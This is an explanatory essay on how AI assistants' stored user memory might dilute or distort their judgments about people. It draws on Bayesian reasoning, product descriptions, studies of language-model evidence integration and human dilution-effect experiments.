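# Can accumulated user memory dilute or distort an assistant's judgments about people?

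## What assistants remember about people and which judgments it can reach

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now store information about their users in one conversation and use it in later ones. This user memory spares people from explaining their job, diet or current project every time. It also means that when a user asks about a person, the assistant receives a lot of other information, much of it unrelated to the question. This information could dilute or distort the assistant's judgment. Dilution moves the judgment toward the middle of the scale because weak or irrelevant facts surround the strong ones. Distortion shifts it in a particular direction that the added facts do not justify.

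Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a colleague who missed two deadlines is unreliable. The assistant has stored forty facts about the user, such as that she leads a small design team, eats no meat, likes short answers, is training for a half marathon and worries about failing in her career. The colleague is the target, meaning the person being judged. The two missed deadlines are evidence about him, but most of the assistant's information is about the user.

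### How a memory reaches an answer

In these products, a language model's parameters are the same for every user, but its context differs. The context is the text the model processes when it writes an answer. It contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the surrounding software adds, including memory.

In March, a user asks for a dinner recipe and mentions that she has stopped eating meat. The system saves a line such as "User is vegetarian" to a store tied to her account, either during the chat or in a background process afterwards. The store grows over the following months, and some systems regularly rewrite it into a shorter text. When she asks about her colleague in October, the system adds the whole store, the shorter text, or only the items that a search finds similar to her question to the model's context. The model then writes its answer from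 all the text in that context. The text includes both the line about meat and a line about the colleague's two missed deadlines, and only the model's interpretation separates evidence about the colleague from facts about the user.

A system that stores a lot about a user has to select what to give the model. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed Gemini 3's context window of one million tokens (word fragments) by orders of magnitude, so Google uses what it calls "context packing" to find and condense the pieces that seem appropriate. By contrast, forty short facts fill about a page, and no technical limit forces a designer to leave any of them out.

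The added text can take several forms, some of which bring more irrelevant material into the colleague question than others. Saved notes are single statements that the user can usually read and delete one by one. A retrieved past chat is a passage from an old conversation that the software finds by searching. A search for "colleague" and "deadline" might return an earlier complaint about the same man, or a passage about the week when the user missed a deadline herself. A memory profile is a written summary of the user placed in the model's context. It tends to cover the whole person, so it includes the half marathon even though the question isn't about running, and it often omits the circumstances in which she mentioned each thing.

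A single long conversation needs no memory store because the earlier turns stay in the context. Experiments on long conversations therefore apply to user memory only by analogy, even though the context contains a similar mixture of text in both cases.

### The products in late 2026

In about two years, ChatGPT's memory has gone from notes to a synthesized profile. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the saved memories of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and tended to go stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers without anyone asking. A more capable version followed on 4 June 2026, and *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that free users would get it too. The new system also revises entries as time passes,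 so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. OpenAI evaluates it on recall, on following preferences and on staying current, all of which concern how well it serves the user.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of information about a user, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT searches this history only when relevant context seems likely to improve the answer. Users can read and correct a memory summary, though it can omit details. A Sources display may appear below a response, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor behind the answer. The user who asks about her colleague therefore cannot fully check which of her forty facts affected the answer.

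Anthropic moved in nearly the opposite direction, from one summary to many separate entries. Its older design, which a small number of organizations still use, summarizes a user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new standalone conversation. That kind of memory reached all free and paid Claude users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*. In the newer design, which Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude writes short topic files while the user chats. Paying users can also have Claude search their old conversations and bring the passages it finds into the current one.

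By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, politics or religious belief, and it never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request. This keeps some of the most loaded facts about a user out of later answers. However, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* now lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, so the colleague may have his own entry. The corresponding list for the older design concentrates on work and has no such item.

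Google started with notes as well. In an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, a user could tell Gemini to remember that she does not own a car. In August 2025, Gemini began to draw on past chats by default, according to TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to*. Personal Intelligence followed in January 2026 and lets users connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, so Gemini can also draw on things the user never told it. Google advertises it as offering insights about "you, your relationships, and people in your world". The newest addition, described in November in Keverenge's (2026) *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, is an editable Memory summary that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences.

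Google has acknowledged that Gemini can draw wrong conclusions about people. A receipt for heavy metal tickets may lead it to conclude that the user likes heavy metal, when she bought them for her brother's birthday. It can also mistake a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a father with hundreds of photos from golf courses. Gemini may infer that he loves golf, when what he loves is his son, who plays it. These examples come without error rates, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often. They are a problem for judgments about people because the assistant has already treated a fact about one person as evidence about another before anyone asks a question.

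### What real memories contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory feature had stored about 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it to the study. Sixty-five of them had stored memories, with 2,050 entries in all. That is about 32 each, so a user with forty is not unusual.

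ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without being asked, so most people in the sample did not choose what their assistant stored about them. The researchers got this figure by searching users' messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory", which they found in only 84 cases. The search would have missed requests worded differently, but it would take a great many of those to change the figure substantially.

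Just over half of the entries (52%) held psychological information, broadly defined. Dash and colleagues used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to represent other people's mental states, and 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs in 11%. One intimate entry recorded that a user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure, particularly over major career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked.

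Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memory entries as directly grounded in what the user had said. They measured this by the overlap of words between a memory and the user's full history, which included earlier memories. The overlap falls to 47% when a memory is compared with only the message that triggered it. Shared words are weak evidence that a memory is faithful to what the user said. In a more informative test, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are probably too harsh, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

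At those rates, about thirty-one of the user's forty facts would restate her words, five or six would be reasonable inferences, and three or four would have little or no support. The weak ones can look harmless, and in memory they look the same as facts the user dictated. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for somebody, apparently a character in a piece of writing, and ChatGPT stored the new occupation as a fact.

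These findings concern only the older saved notes, which ChatGPT wrote during conversations. They don't show whether a profile that a background process keeps rewriting contains more inference or less.

### The judgments at stake

People ask assistants for many kinds of judgments about themselves and others. The table pairs an invented question of each kind with the stored facts that could reasonably count as evidence.

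| Judgment | Example question | Stored facts that could count |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ability | Am I ready to lead a bigger team? | Earlier projects and how they ended |
| The user's character | Was I selfish to skip the wedding? | Her conduct in similar situations |
| The user's mood | Why does everything feel like too much? | Recent remarks about sleep, stress or loneliness |
| A risk to the user | Is it safe for me to stop this medication? | Diagnoses and past crises |
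| Who is right in a dispute | Is my sister wrong to want the house sold? | Earlier accounts of the quarrel, all from one side |
| A third person's motives | Is my manager trying to push me out? | Earlier dealings with the manager |
| A third person's competence | Is my colleague unreliable? | The colleague's record at work |

In the first four rows, the user is the target of the judgment, and memory can help a great deal. For example, an assistant that knows about a past crisis has good reason to answer the medication question differently. But much of what it remembers is still irrelevant, because it records whatever came up in conversation. Memories that are mostly wishes and preferences contain little about ability.

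The last three rows involve somebody else, and the user's own traits are seldom evidence about that person. One check is whether a stored fact would be more likely if the colleague were unreliable than if he were dependable. The user would eat no meat, train for the half marathon and want short answers either way. Her worry about failure might make his delays bother her more, but it didn't cause them and isn't evidence of how he works.

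There are exceptions, so it is hard to settle the matter just by removing the user from the question. Some facts stored under her name are about the situation she shares with the colleague. If she moved one of the deadlines forward at short notice, that bears directly on whether missing it was his fault. Other facts bear on how reliable her account is. The assistant has probably never dealt with the colleague, and what it knows about him came from her. If its memory shows that she called four previous colleagues unreliable within a year, her description of the fifth deserves a little less weight, although he may be exactly as she describes him.

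Earlier remarks about the colleague can lead an assistant to count the same evidence twice, even though they seem to be the most useful memories. Suppose the user complained in June about the first missed deadline, and the assistant stored the complaint. When she mentions two missed deadlines in October, the assistant has three reports of two events in its context, all from her. A model that treats the June note as separate confirmation will be more certain than the evidence allows, even if it has no tendency to take the user's side.

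A remembered fact can also help with the rest of an answer even when it is irrelevant to the judgment. If a user asks whether her colleague is unreliable, the fact that she hates confrontation is no evidence about him, but it matters a good deal for how she might raise the subject with him. People usually ask for a judgment and advice together, and the assistant answers both from the same context.

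## What relevant, weak and irrelevant information should do to a judgment

To tell whether forty remembered facts made an assistant's view of the colleague worse, we need to know what that view should have been. Probability theory provides a standard, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose 40% of unreliable colleagues and 10% of dependable ones miss two deadlines in a year. Two missed deadlines then have a likelihood ratio of 4 for the conclusion that the colleague is unreliable.

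Diagnostic information has a ratio other than 1. It should raise the probability of the conclusion if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. Weakly diagnostic information has a ratio close to 1 and should change the probability only slightly. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) illustrated this with two bags of candy, one with 55 caramels in a hundred and the other with 45. Drawing a caramel has a ratio of about 1.2, so it should raise the probability that it came from the first bag from 50% to 55%. Nondiagnostic information has a ratio of exactly 1 and should not change the probability. For example, the user's half marathon is nondiagnostic about the colleague.

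The ratio depends on how the evidence comes about, and a judge can get it wrong. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiment in *Fooling Yourself*. They fixed the ratios in advance, and people still treated some uninformative clues as informative. Nobody can fix the ratios for a real colleague, so in practice somebody has to estimate them. The numbers below are invented.

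### Adding and averaging

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, gives the rule in this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With several independent items of evidence, the judge multiplies the odds by each item's likelihood ratio. On a logarithmic scale this is addition, so a judge who follows the rule adds up the evidence, and an item with a ratio of 1 adds nothing.

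A judge who averages works out the probability each item would imply by itself and takes the mean. Starting from even odds, the missed deadlines alone imply 0.80, an item with a ratio of 1 implies 0.50, and an item with a ratio of 1.1 implies 0.52. The two methods give different results once the judge has any information beyond the missed deadlines.

| Evidence that the colleague is unreliable | Adding | Averaging |
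|---|---|---|
| One item with ratio 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same item and six with ratio 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| The same item and six independent ones with ratio 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

In the middle row, averaging changes the judgment when it should stay the same. In the bottom row, averaging moves the judgment in the wrong direction. The judge gets six more reasons to think the colleague unreliable and ends up thinking him more reliable.

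People can make this mistake without calculating a mean. Lopes proposes that they adjust their current judgment toward the value of whatever they see next. A new item that supports the same conclusion less strongly would then lower the judgment, when it should raise it. In one of her experiments, people who saw strong support followed by weaker support adjusted upward, as they should have, only a quarter of the time.

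Averaging also fails when the items are equally strong. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, observe that people do not recognize how two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% and there are two independent signals of it, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Either signal alone raises the probability to about 9%, which still seems low. Together they raise it to about 50%, but averaging the two 9% estimates gives only 9%. Among the judgments people bring to assistants, those about a risk to the user are the most likely to involve several weak signals of a rare event.

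Averaging is the right method for some problems. If five coworkers each rate the colleague's work out of ten, the mean is a sensible estimate. But it is a mistake to count a fact that has nothing to do with him as a sixth rating at the middle of the scale.

Adding can also go wrong, because small errors in the ratios accumulate. If a judge reads each of forty irrelevant facts as slightly incriminating, with a ratio of 1.1 where the true ratio is 1, the odds grow by a factor of 45 and the probability rises from 0.80 to above 0.99. So the same forty facts can make a judge's estimate far too low or far too high, depending on how the judge combines them.

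### Dilution, distortion and distraction

Dilution occurs when adding nondiagnostic or weakly diagnostic information makes a judgment less extreme, meaning closer to the neutral or average value on its scale. Suppose an assistant without memory puts the probability that the colleague is unreliable at 0.80, and the same assistant with the forty facts puts it at 0.60. For another colleague, who always delivers early, adding the facts raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.40, so both judgments move toward the middle. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, also count it as dilution when weak support, not just irrelevant detail, reduces belief in a conclusion.

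Distortion, an unjustified shift in a particular direction, can make a judgment either more or less extreme. If the model treats the user's worry about failure as a sign that people let her down, its estimate may rise from 0.80 to 0.90 for the first colleague and from 0.20 to 0.35 for the punctual one, making both look worse. One case is often not enough to tell distortion from dilution, because a fall from 0.80 to 0.60 could also come from a general leniency toward coworkers. Leniency would lower the punctual colleague's figure too, perhaps to 0.10, whereas dilution would raise it to 0.40.

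Distraction is a loss of accuracy on a task caused by irrelevant text in the context. For example, the user asks how many deadlines her colleague has missed, and the assistant answers three because it has included one that she missed herself. This error is measured against a correct answer, not against a midpoint or by its direction. The wrong count could then distort a judgment about his reliability.

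A simple index measures how much extremity a judgment has lost:

dilution index = 1 − (extremity with the added information ÷ extremity without it)

The index is 0 if the judgment hasn't changed, 1 if it has moved to neutral, and negative if it has become more extreme. With 0.50 as neutral, the averaging judge who drops from 0.80 to 0.54 has gone from an extremity of 0.30 to 0.043, which gives an index of 0.86. For the six weak but supportive items, the judge's index is 0.79, but the correct index is −0.25 because the probability should have risen to 0.88. The index therefore has to be compared with its correct value, since a judge who stays at 0.80 on these items scores 0 but has still given the evidence too little weight.

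The dilution index also depends on the choice of neutral point. If one colleague in ten is unreliable, two missed deadlines with a combined likelihood ratio of 4 raise the probability that a colleague is unreliable from 0.10 to 0.31. Suppose irrelevant facts then move the judgment to 0.40. If the neutral point is 0.50, this is dilution, with an index of 0.48. If it is the average of 0.10, the judgment has become more extreme and the index is −0.44. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, avoided this ambiguity by telling people what to answer if they had no useful information. For a student's grade average the answer was 3.0, and for the likelihood that a man was a child abuser it was the midpoint of the scale.

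Two other cases need separate treatment. If the initial judgment was neutral, the index is undefined because it divides by zero. If the judgment crosses the neutral point, say from 0.80 to 0.30, the index is only 0.33, which looks mild even though the verdict has reversed.

### Cases that test the definitions

Some facts look nondiagnostic but are evidence that a person is average. If the assistant's memory includes a middling last review for the colleague, moving toward a middling judgment is not a mistake. Before their experiment, Tetlock and Boettger checked for this by asking 40 people whether each supposedly irrelevant detail pointed to an average student or to nothing at all. For every detail, more than 80% chose nothing at all.

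**Redundant facts.** Suppose each of the two missed deadlines has a ratio of 2, so their combined ratio is 4. If the assistant also counts the user's June complaint about the first one as new evidence, it multiplies by 2 again and arrives at 0.89 instead of 0.80. This is distortion, and it makes the dilution index negative. The complaint is diagnostic by itself, but it adds almost nothing once the assistant knows about the deadline, so the assistant should use the complaint's ratio given everything it already knows.

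How much evidence repeated reports from one source add depends on how correlated their errors are. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates this for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones if the source's errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between reports is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and only one if the reports always agree. When the prompt stated these parameters, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability almost every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones.

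An assistant reading its memory is rarely told how dependent two complaints are. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases. Some of these misses were unavoidable because the exact answer required numbers the models had not seen. Telling models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

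**Stale facts.** A note's ratio can shrink as the note ages. Suppose the assistant saved "colleague misses deadlines" while the colleague was covering two jobs, and he now has one. The note might have had a ratio of 4 then, which supports a probability of 0.80, and 1.5 today, which supports 0.60. An assistant that drops from 0.80 to 0.60 on seeing the date has an index of 0.67, but the drop is correct because the date is diagnostic. Lopes raises the possibility that a judge who updates a running verdict with each item will fail to notice when a new item conflicts with an earlier one or repeats it. A memory system that rewrites its notes into a profile and drops the dates makes such conflicts even harder to notice.

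Some facts matter only in combination. One stored line gives 3 October as the date of the second deadline. Another, from a chat about the holiday rota, records that the colleague was on leave from 1 to 10 October. Neither alone is evidence about his reliability, but together they excuse the second missed deadline, and the probability should fall from 0.80 to 0.67. Multiplying the separate ratios gives the wrong answer because the items are not independent. Anyone designing a test with "irrelevant" facts has to check them as a set, as Tetlock and Boettger did with their details about the student and the patient.

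**Facts about the user's reliability.** The assistant knows of the missed deadlines only through her. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) contains a formula for evidence that arrives through a fallible reporter. If p is the probability that the evidence itself points the right way and q is the probability that the reporter passes it on truthfully, the ratio of the report is

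[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] ÷ [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

With p at 0.8 and a perfect reporter, the ratio is 4. If the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, the ratio drops to about 2.1, and the probability that the colleague is unreliable falls from 0.80 to 0.68. So a memory that the user tends to exaggerate, which contains nothing about the colleague, can correctly move the judgment 40% of the way back to 0.5. Anyone who classed that memory as irrelevant because it is about the user would mistake a correct inference for dilution.

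**Dilution can improve a first judgment that was too extreme.** Suppose the right answer is 0.68, but the assistant, given only the two missed deadlines, says 0.80. The forty facts then lower its answer to 0.70, although they don't justify a change. This dilution cuts its error from 0.12 to 0.02. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found this pattern in people, who were fairly accurate with the irrelevant evidence included and overconfident without it. Dilution can also make a judgment worse. In a bead-drawing experiment by Shanteau that Hotaling and colleagues recount, people put the probability at 69% when Bayes' rule gives 84%, and uninformative beads then lowered their estimate to 61%. The dilution index there is 0.45, and all of that dilution made the judgment less accurate. The index therefore has to be read together with a measure of accuracy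 wherever one exists.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

There is a well-known argument that an assistant should never be worse off for having the forty facts. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The version that Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out rests on premises that can be listed as follows:

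1. Getting and using the information costs nothing.
2. What the reasoner learns is true, and exactly one of the possible findings will turn out to hold.
3. The reasoner revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule.
4. It then chooses the option with the highest expected value, and what it values has not changed.
5. Learning the information does not affect how the options turn out.

It follows that deciding after learning has at least as high an expected value as deciding before. The intuitive reason is Savage's, which Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Any choice open to the reasoner beforehand is still open afterwards. In symbols, with findings E and available actions A,

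Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

The left side averages the results of choosing the best action for each finding, while the right side requires the reasoner to choose one action for all of them.

Suppose the user is deciding whether to take a project away from her colleague. Taking it away is worth 6 to her whether or not he is dependable. Leaving it with him is worth 10 if he is dependable and nothing if he isn't. At even odds, leaving it is worth 5 on average, so she takes it away and gets 6. Now suppose she checks his record first. The probability of a bad record is 0.8 if he is unreliable and 0.2 if he is dependable. If the record is bad, she takes the project away and gets 6. If it is good, she leaves the project with him and gets 8 on average. Good and bad records are equally likely, so she gets 7 on average by checking first. If the record were irrelevant,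 she would get 6 whether or not she read it.

The guarantee holds only on average, as calculated from the reasoner's own probabilities. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so she plans to stay in. She then learns, correctly, that it won't rain, so she goes out, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of 8. One bad answer after an assistant uses a memory is therefore only weak evidence against memory. Pettigrew also describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, in which more evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's probabilities. That version fits an assistant better because users often want a judgment rather than a decision.

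The argument applies to information a reasoner already has as well as information it might collect. Good treated existing evidence as a record and consulting that record as another observation, which is close to a literal description of user memory.

Extra information can leave even an ideal reasoner worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, for whom learning the villain's name would spoil the novel. In a game that Wheeler takes from the economist Martin Osborne, a player who learns the state of the world gets at most 1.5 instead of 2, because her opponent knows that she knows and plays differently. Both cases violate the theorem's assumption that learning something doesn't change the outcomes. Something similar could happen if a user starts telling an assistant less because she knows it keeps her complaints.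 But this is a side issue for the colleague question, because the facts are already in the context and the colleague doesn't know they are there.

The premise about Bayes' rule fails for a real judge, and so does the freedom to ignore an observation. This is a bigger problem than computation, since a page of short facts takes little to process. To ignore a fact, a judge has to recognize that its likelihood ratio is 1 and then reason exactly as if it were absent. Suppose the user reads the record alongside six irrelevant facts and averages them all. After a good record, she puts the probability that he is unreliable at 0.46, when it should be 0.20, so she takes the project away and gets 6. She also gets 6 after a bad record, so the six facts have removed all the benefit of reading it.

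Language models vary widely in how well they ignore information that shouldn't change their judgment. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026), neutral additions to 4,545 patient updates did not change the predicted risk, and redundant additions left it unchanged 97% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) is less reassuring. When new evidence included a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem, nine models gave their own earlier odds between 20% and 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule would give them. At a weight of 50%, a 9 to 1 preference between two answers shrinks to 3 to 1, even if the new evidence mentions neither.

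Irrelevant information can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning under changing evidence, includes updates that have no bearing on the question. On the easy problems, the small Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these updates, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time. But in at least one condition, irrelevant updates changed Gemma's confidence as much as relevant ones did. An assistant like that could call the colleague unreliable with or without the forty facts but be less sure with them, and a test that recorded only its verdict would miss the dilution.

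## The dilution effect in human judgment

Psychologists have studied the dilution effect in people since the 1970s. In most of these experiments, people read a short description of a stranger and make a prediction about him. A memory profile is also a short written description of a person with a lot of irrelevant detail, so these experiments are the closest human counterpart to an assistant's situation. They apply to language models only by analogy, because they tested people.

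### From beads to students

Some of the earliest experiments used beads because the right answer can be calculated. In Shanteau's 1975 experiment, one box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) gives the average estimate at each stage. After seeing two white beads, people put the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box at 69.3%. Although a pair with one bead of each color is equally likely from either box, seeing one lowered the estimate to 64.0%, and seeing another lowered it to 60.6%.

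Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found the same drift toward 50% after neutral samples. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that the experimenters in that study picked the sequences beforehand instead of drawing them at random. A suspicious participant could therefore have seen some purpose in the neutral samples.

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) and Zukier (1982) extended the effect to judgments about people. Tetlock and Boettger, who built on both studies, describe the best-known case. People who learned that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week drew strong conclusions about his grades. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, their predictions moved back toward the average, sometimes dramatically.

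Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a fact about a houseplant, so the researchers had raters pick out the irrelevant facts, as Tetlock and Boettger later did. In these studies, "irrelevant" therefore means that a panel of raters judged the fact irrelevant, whereas with beads, irrelevance follows from the contents of the boxes.

### When people have to justify their judgment

Earlier studies had found that people are less prone to several biases, including overconfidence, when they expect to justify their judgments to others. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the same expectation would worsen dilution, because it encourages people to use all the information they are given.

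They divided 160 undergraduates into sixteen groups of ten. Everyone read about a student called Robert and predicted his grade average. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also read irrelevant facts, such as that his friends consider him honest, he plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he has never dated anyone for longer than two months. A third set of groups read extra facts that pointed the same way as his study hours. For example, if he studied only 3 hours, they might read that he finds his courses boring. A fourth set read extra facts that pointed the opposite way.

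Half the students learned before reading anything that they would be interviewed about how they formed their impressions, and they signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. The experimenter assured the other half that nobody could trace their answers to them. Both groups were told that the information might or might not be useful.

The table shows how extreme the predictions were, measured as the distance from an average grade of 3.0. It combines the 3-hour and 31-hour versions, which gave almost mirror-image results.

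| What the students knew about Robert | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.575 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The dilution index for students who expected no interview is 1 − (0.315 ÷ 0.575), or 0.45, so the irrelevant facts removed 45% of the extremity of their predictions. For those who expected an interview, it is 1 − (0.11 ÷ 0.62), or 0.82. The predicted grade for the Robert who studied 31 hours fell from about 3.6 to 3.3 in the first group and from about 3.6 to 3.1 in the second. Students who expected an interview moved nearly as far toward the average after reading about tennis and honesty as after reading real evidence against their first conclusion, which removed 88% of the extremity.

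The results were similar in a second scenario, in which students rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser on an 11-point scale. The incriminating version mentioned violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and the reassuring one mentioned volunteer work at a school. The irrelevant facts included an IQ of 110, a skiing injury and a liking for jokes. Adding these facts cut the extremity of the ratings from 2.35 to 1.45 (38%) among students who expected no interview and from 2.55 to 0.45 (82%) among those who did.

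Students who expected an interview seem to have made more use of everything they read, whether it was useful or not. A simpler explanation, that they feared being caught out with a bold answer, doesn't fit the other rows of the table. Their answers were no milder than the other students' when they had only the study hours, and were bolder when extra facts supported an extreme answer.

Each student spent five minutes writing down thoughts before making a prediction, and these notes suggest how this happened. One student took the two-month limit on Robert's relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness was superficial. A third inferred from the tennis that he had a lot of energy, which would help. Tetlock and Boettger had coders score the notes from 1 to 7 for how many interpretations students considered and how much they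 connected them. Among students who read only about study hours, scores were about the same whether or not they expected an interview (1.35 and 1.40), but among those who also read irrelevant facts, students who expected an interview averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Students who read irrelevant facts also tended to make milder predictions if their scores were higher (a correlation of −0.46). The scores accounted for only part of the interview's effect on predictions.

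Finding meaning in trivia cannot fully explain the dilution effect. People counted the tennis in Robert's favor and the short relationships against him. If they made such readings at random, the mistakes would mostly cancel out and the average prediction would stay about where it was, so something else must move it toward the middle.

The percentages are rough, since each figure in the table is the mean for only 20 students. In both scenarios, the difference between the two dilution effects was statistically significant only at the 5% level.

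### Larger and newer experiments

The evidence about moral judgments comes from much bigger samples. In *The Moral Dilution Effect*, McHugh and Igou (2025) ran four studies with 2,535 people in total. When a description contained irrelevant details, people judged bad actors less harshly and good actors less favorably. The effect was more robust for bad actors. McHugh and Igou tested whether people judged bad actors less harshly because the details made them seem more human, and rejected that explanation.

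Albertazzi and colleagues had 379 people work out which of two suspects was behind a series of thefts, or solve the same problem with colored balls. In each of ten rounds, there was a 45% chance of a clue naming the real thief, a 30% chance of one naming the other man, and a 25% chance of one naming neither, whoever was guilty. Participants knew these figures and earned more for more accurate answers. One group got the unhelpful clues as part of the story, such as a pair of police sketches too similar to tell the suspects apart. A second group read the same story, but in those rounds they saw a message saying there was no new information. The third group drew balls from urns, with white balls as the uninformative draw.

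Under Bayes' rule, stated probabilities should not change in the uninformative rounds. They changed by an average of 0.142 with story clues, 0.103 with white balls and 0.051 with the plain message. The plain message provides a baseline because people adjusted their answers somewhat even when they knew they had learned nothing. Subtracting that baseline leaves roughly 0.09 for the story clues themselves.

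Many of the changes were resets, in which a participant who had favored one suspect went straight to 0.5. Among participants who got story clues, 37% behaved most like someone who resets after every irrelevant clue, compared with 9% of those who got the plain message. The resets also tended to last. When a useful clue followed a reset in the story condition, the next answer was on average 4 percentage points from the answer expected if the participant had updated from 0.5, and 19 points from the one expected if they had returned to their earlier belief.

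A reset has a dilution index of 1 because the judge discards all the earlier evidence. Group averages can hide resets, since an average loss of 45% could mean that everyone's judgment lost about half its strength, or that nearly half the people's judgments lost all of it while the others ignored the irrelevant facts. The published averages for Robert fit either explanation.

Irrelevant information sometimes distorts people's judgments rather than pushing them toward the middle. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kieren and Weber in which uninformative signals moved beliefs in a direction that depended on whether the signal was positive or negative. This distortion could occur alongside dilution in the same judgment.

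The theft experiment was preregistered, meaning its design was put on public record beforehand, but it is a new experiment, and its irrelevant clues describe an investigation, not a person. There appears to be no preregistered replication of the student studies by Nisbett and colleagues or by Tetlock and Boettger. Dilution has appeared in so many kinds of task that its existence is hard to doubt, but nobody knows with any precision how large it is when people judge other people.

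### Why irrelevant facts weaken good evidence

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley thought that people predict what someone will do by comparing him with a stereotype. On this view, hearing that Robert studies three hours a week brings to mind a typical failing student, and the better he matches that picture, the worse the grades people predict. Amos Tversky had proposed in 1977 that similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with the features that only one of them has. In its simplest form,

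similarity = a × (shared features) − b × (unshared features)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. If we know only about Robert's three hours of study, his similarity to the failing student is 1. Adding four facts that are not part of the stereotype, like his tennis and his honesty, reduces it to 0.2, even if none of them suggests good grades.

McHugh and Igou derived their prediction about moral judgments from this account, and their results agree with it. But the account does not easily explain dilution with beads, which have no personality to compare with a stereotype. It also does not easily explain the theft story, in which irrelevant clues that described neither suspect still moved people's estimates back to 0.5.

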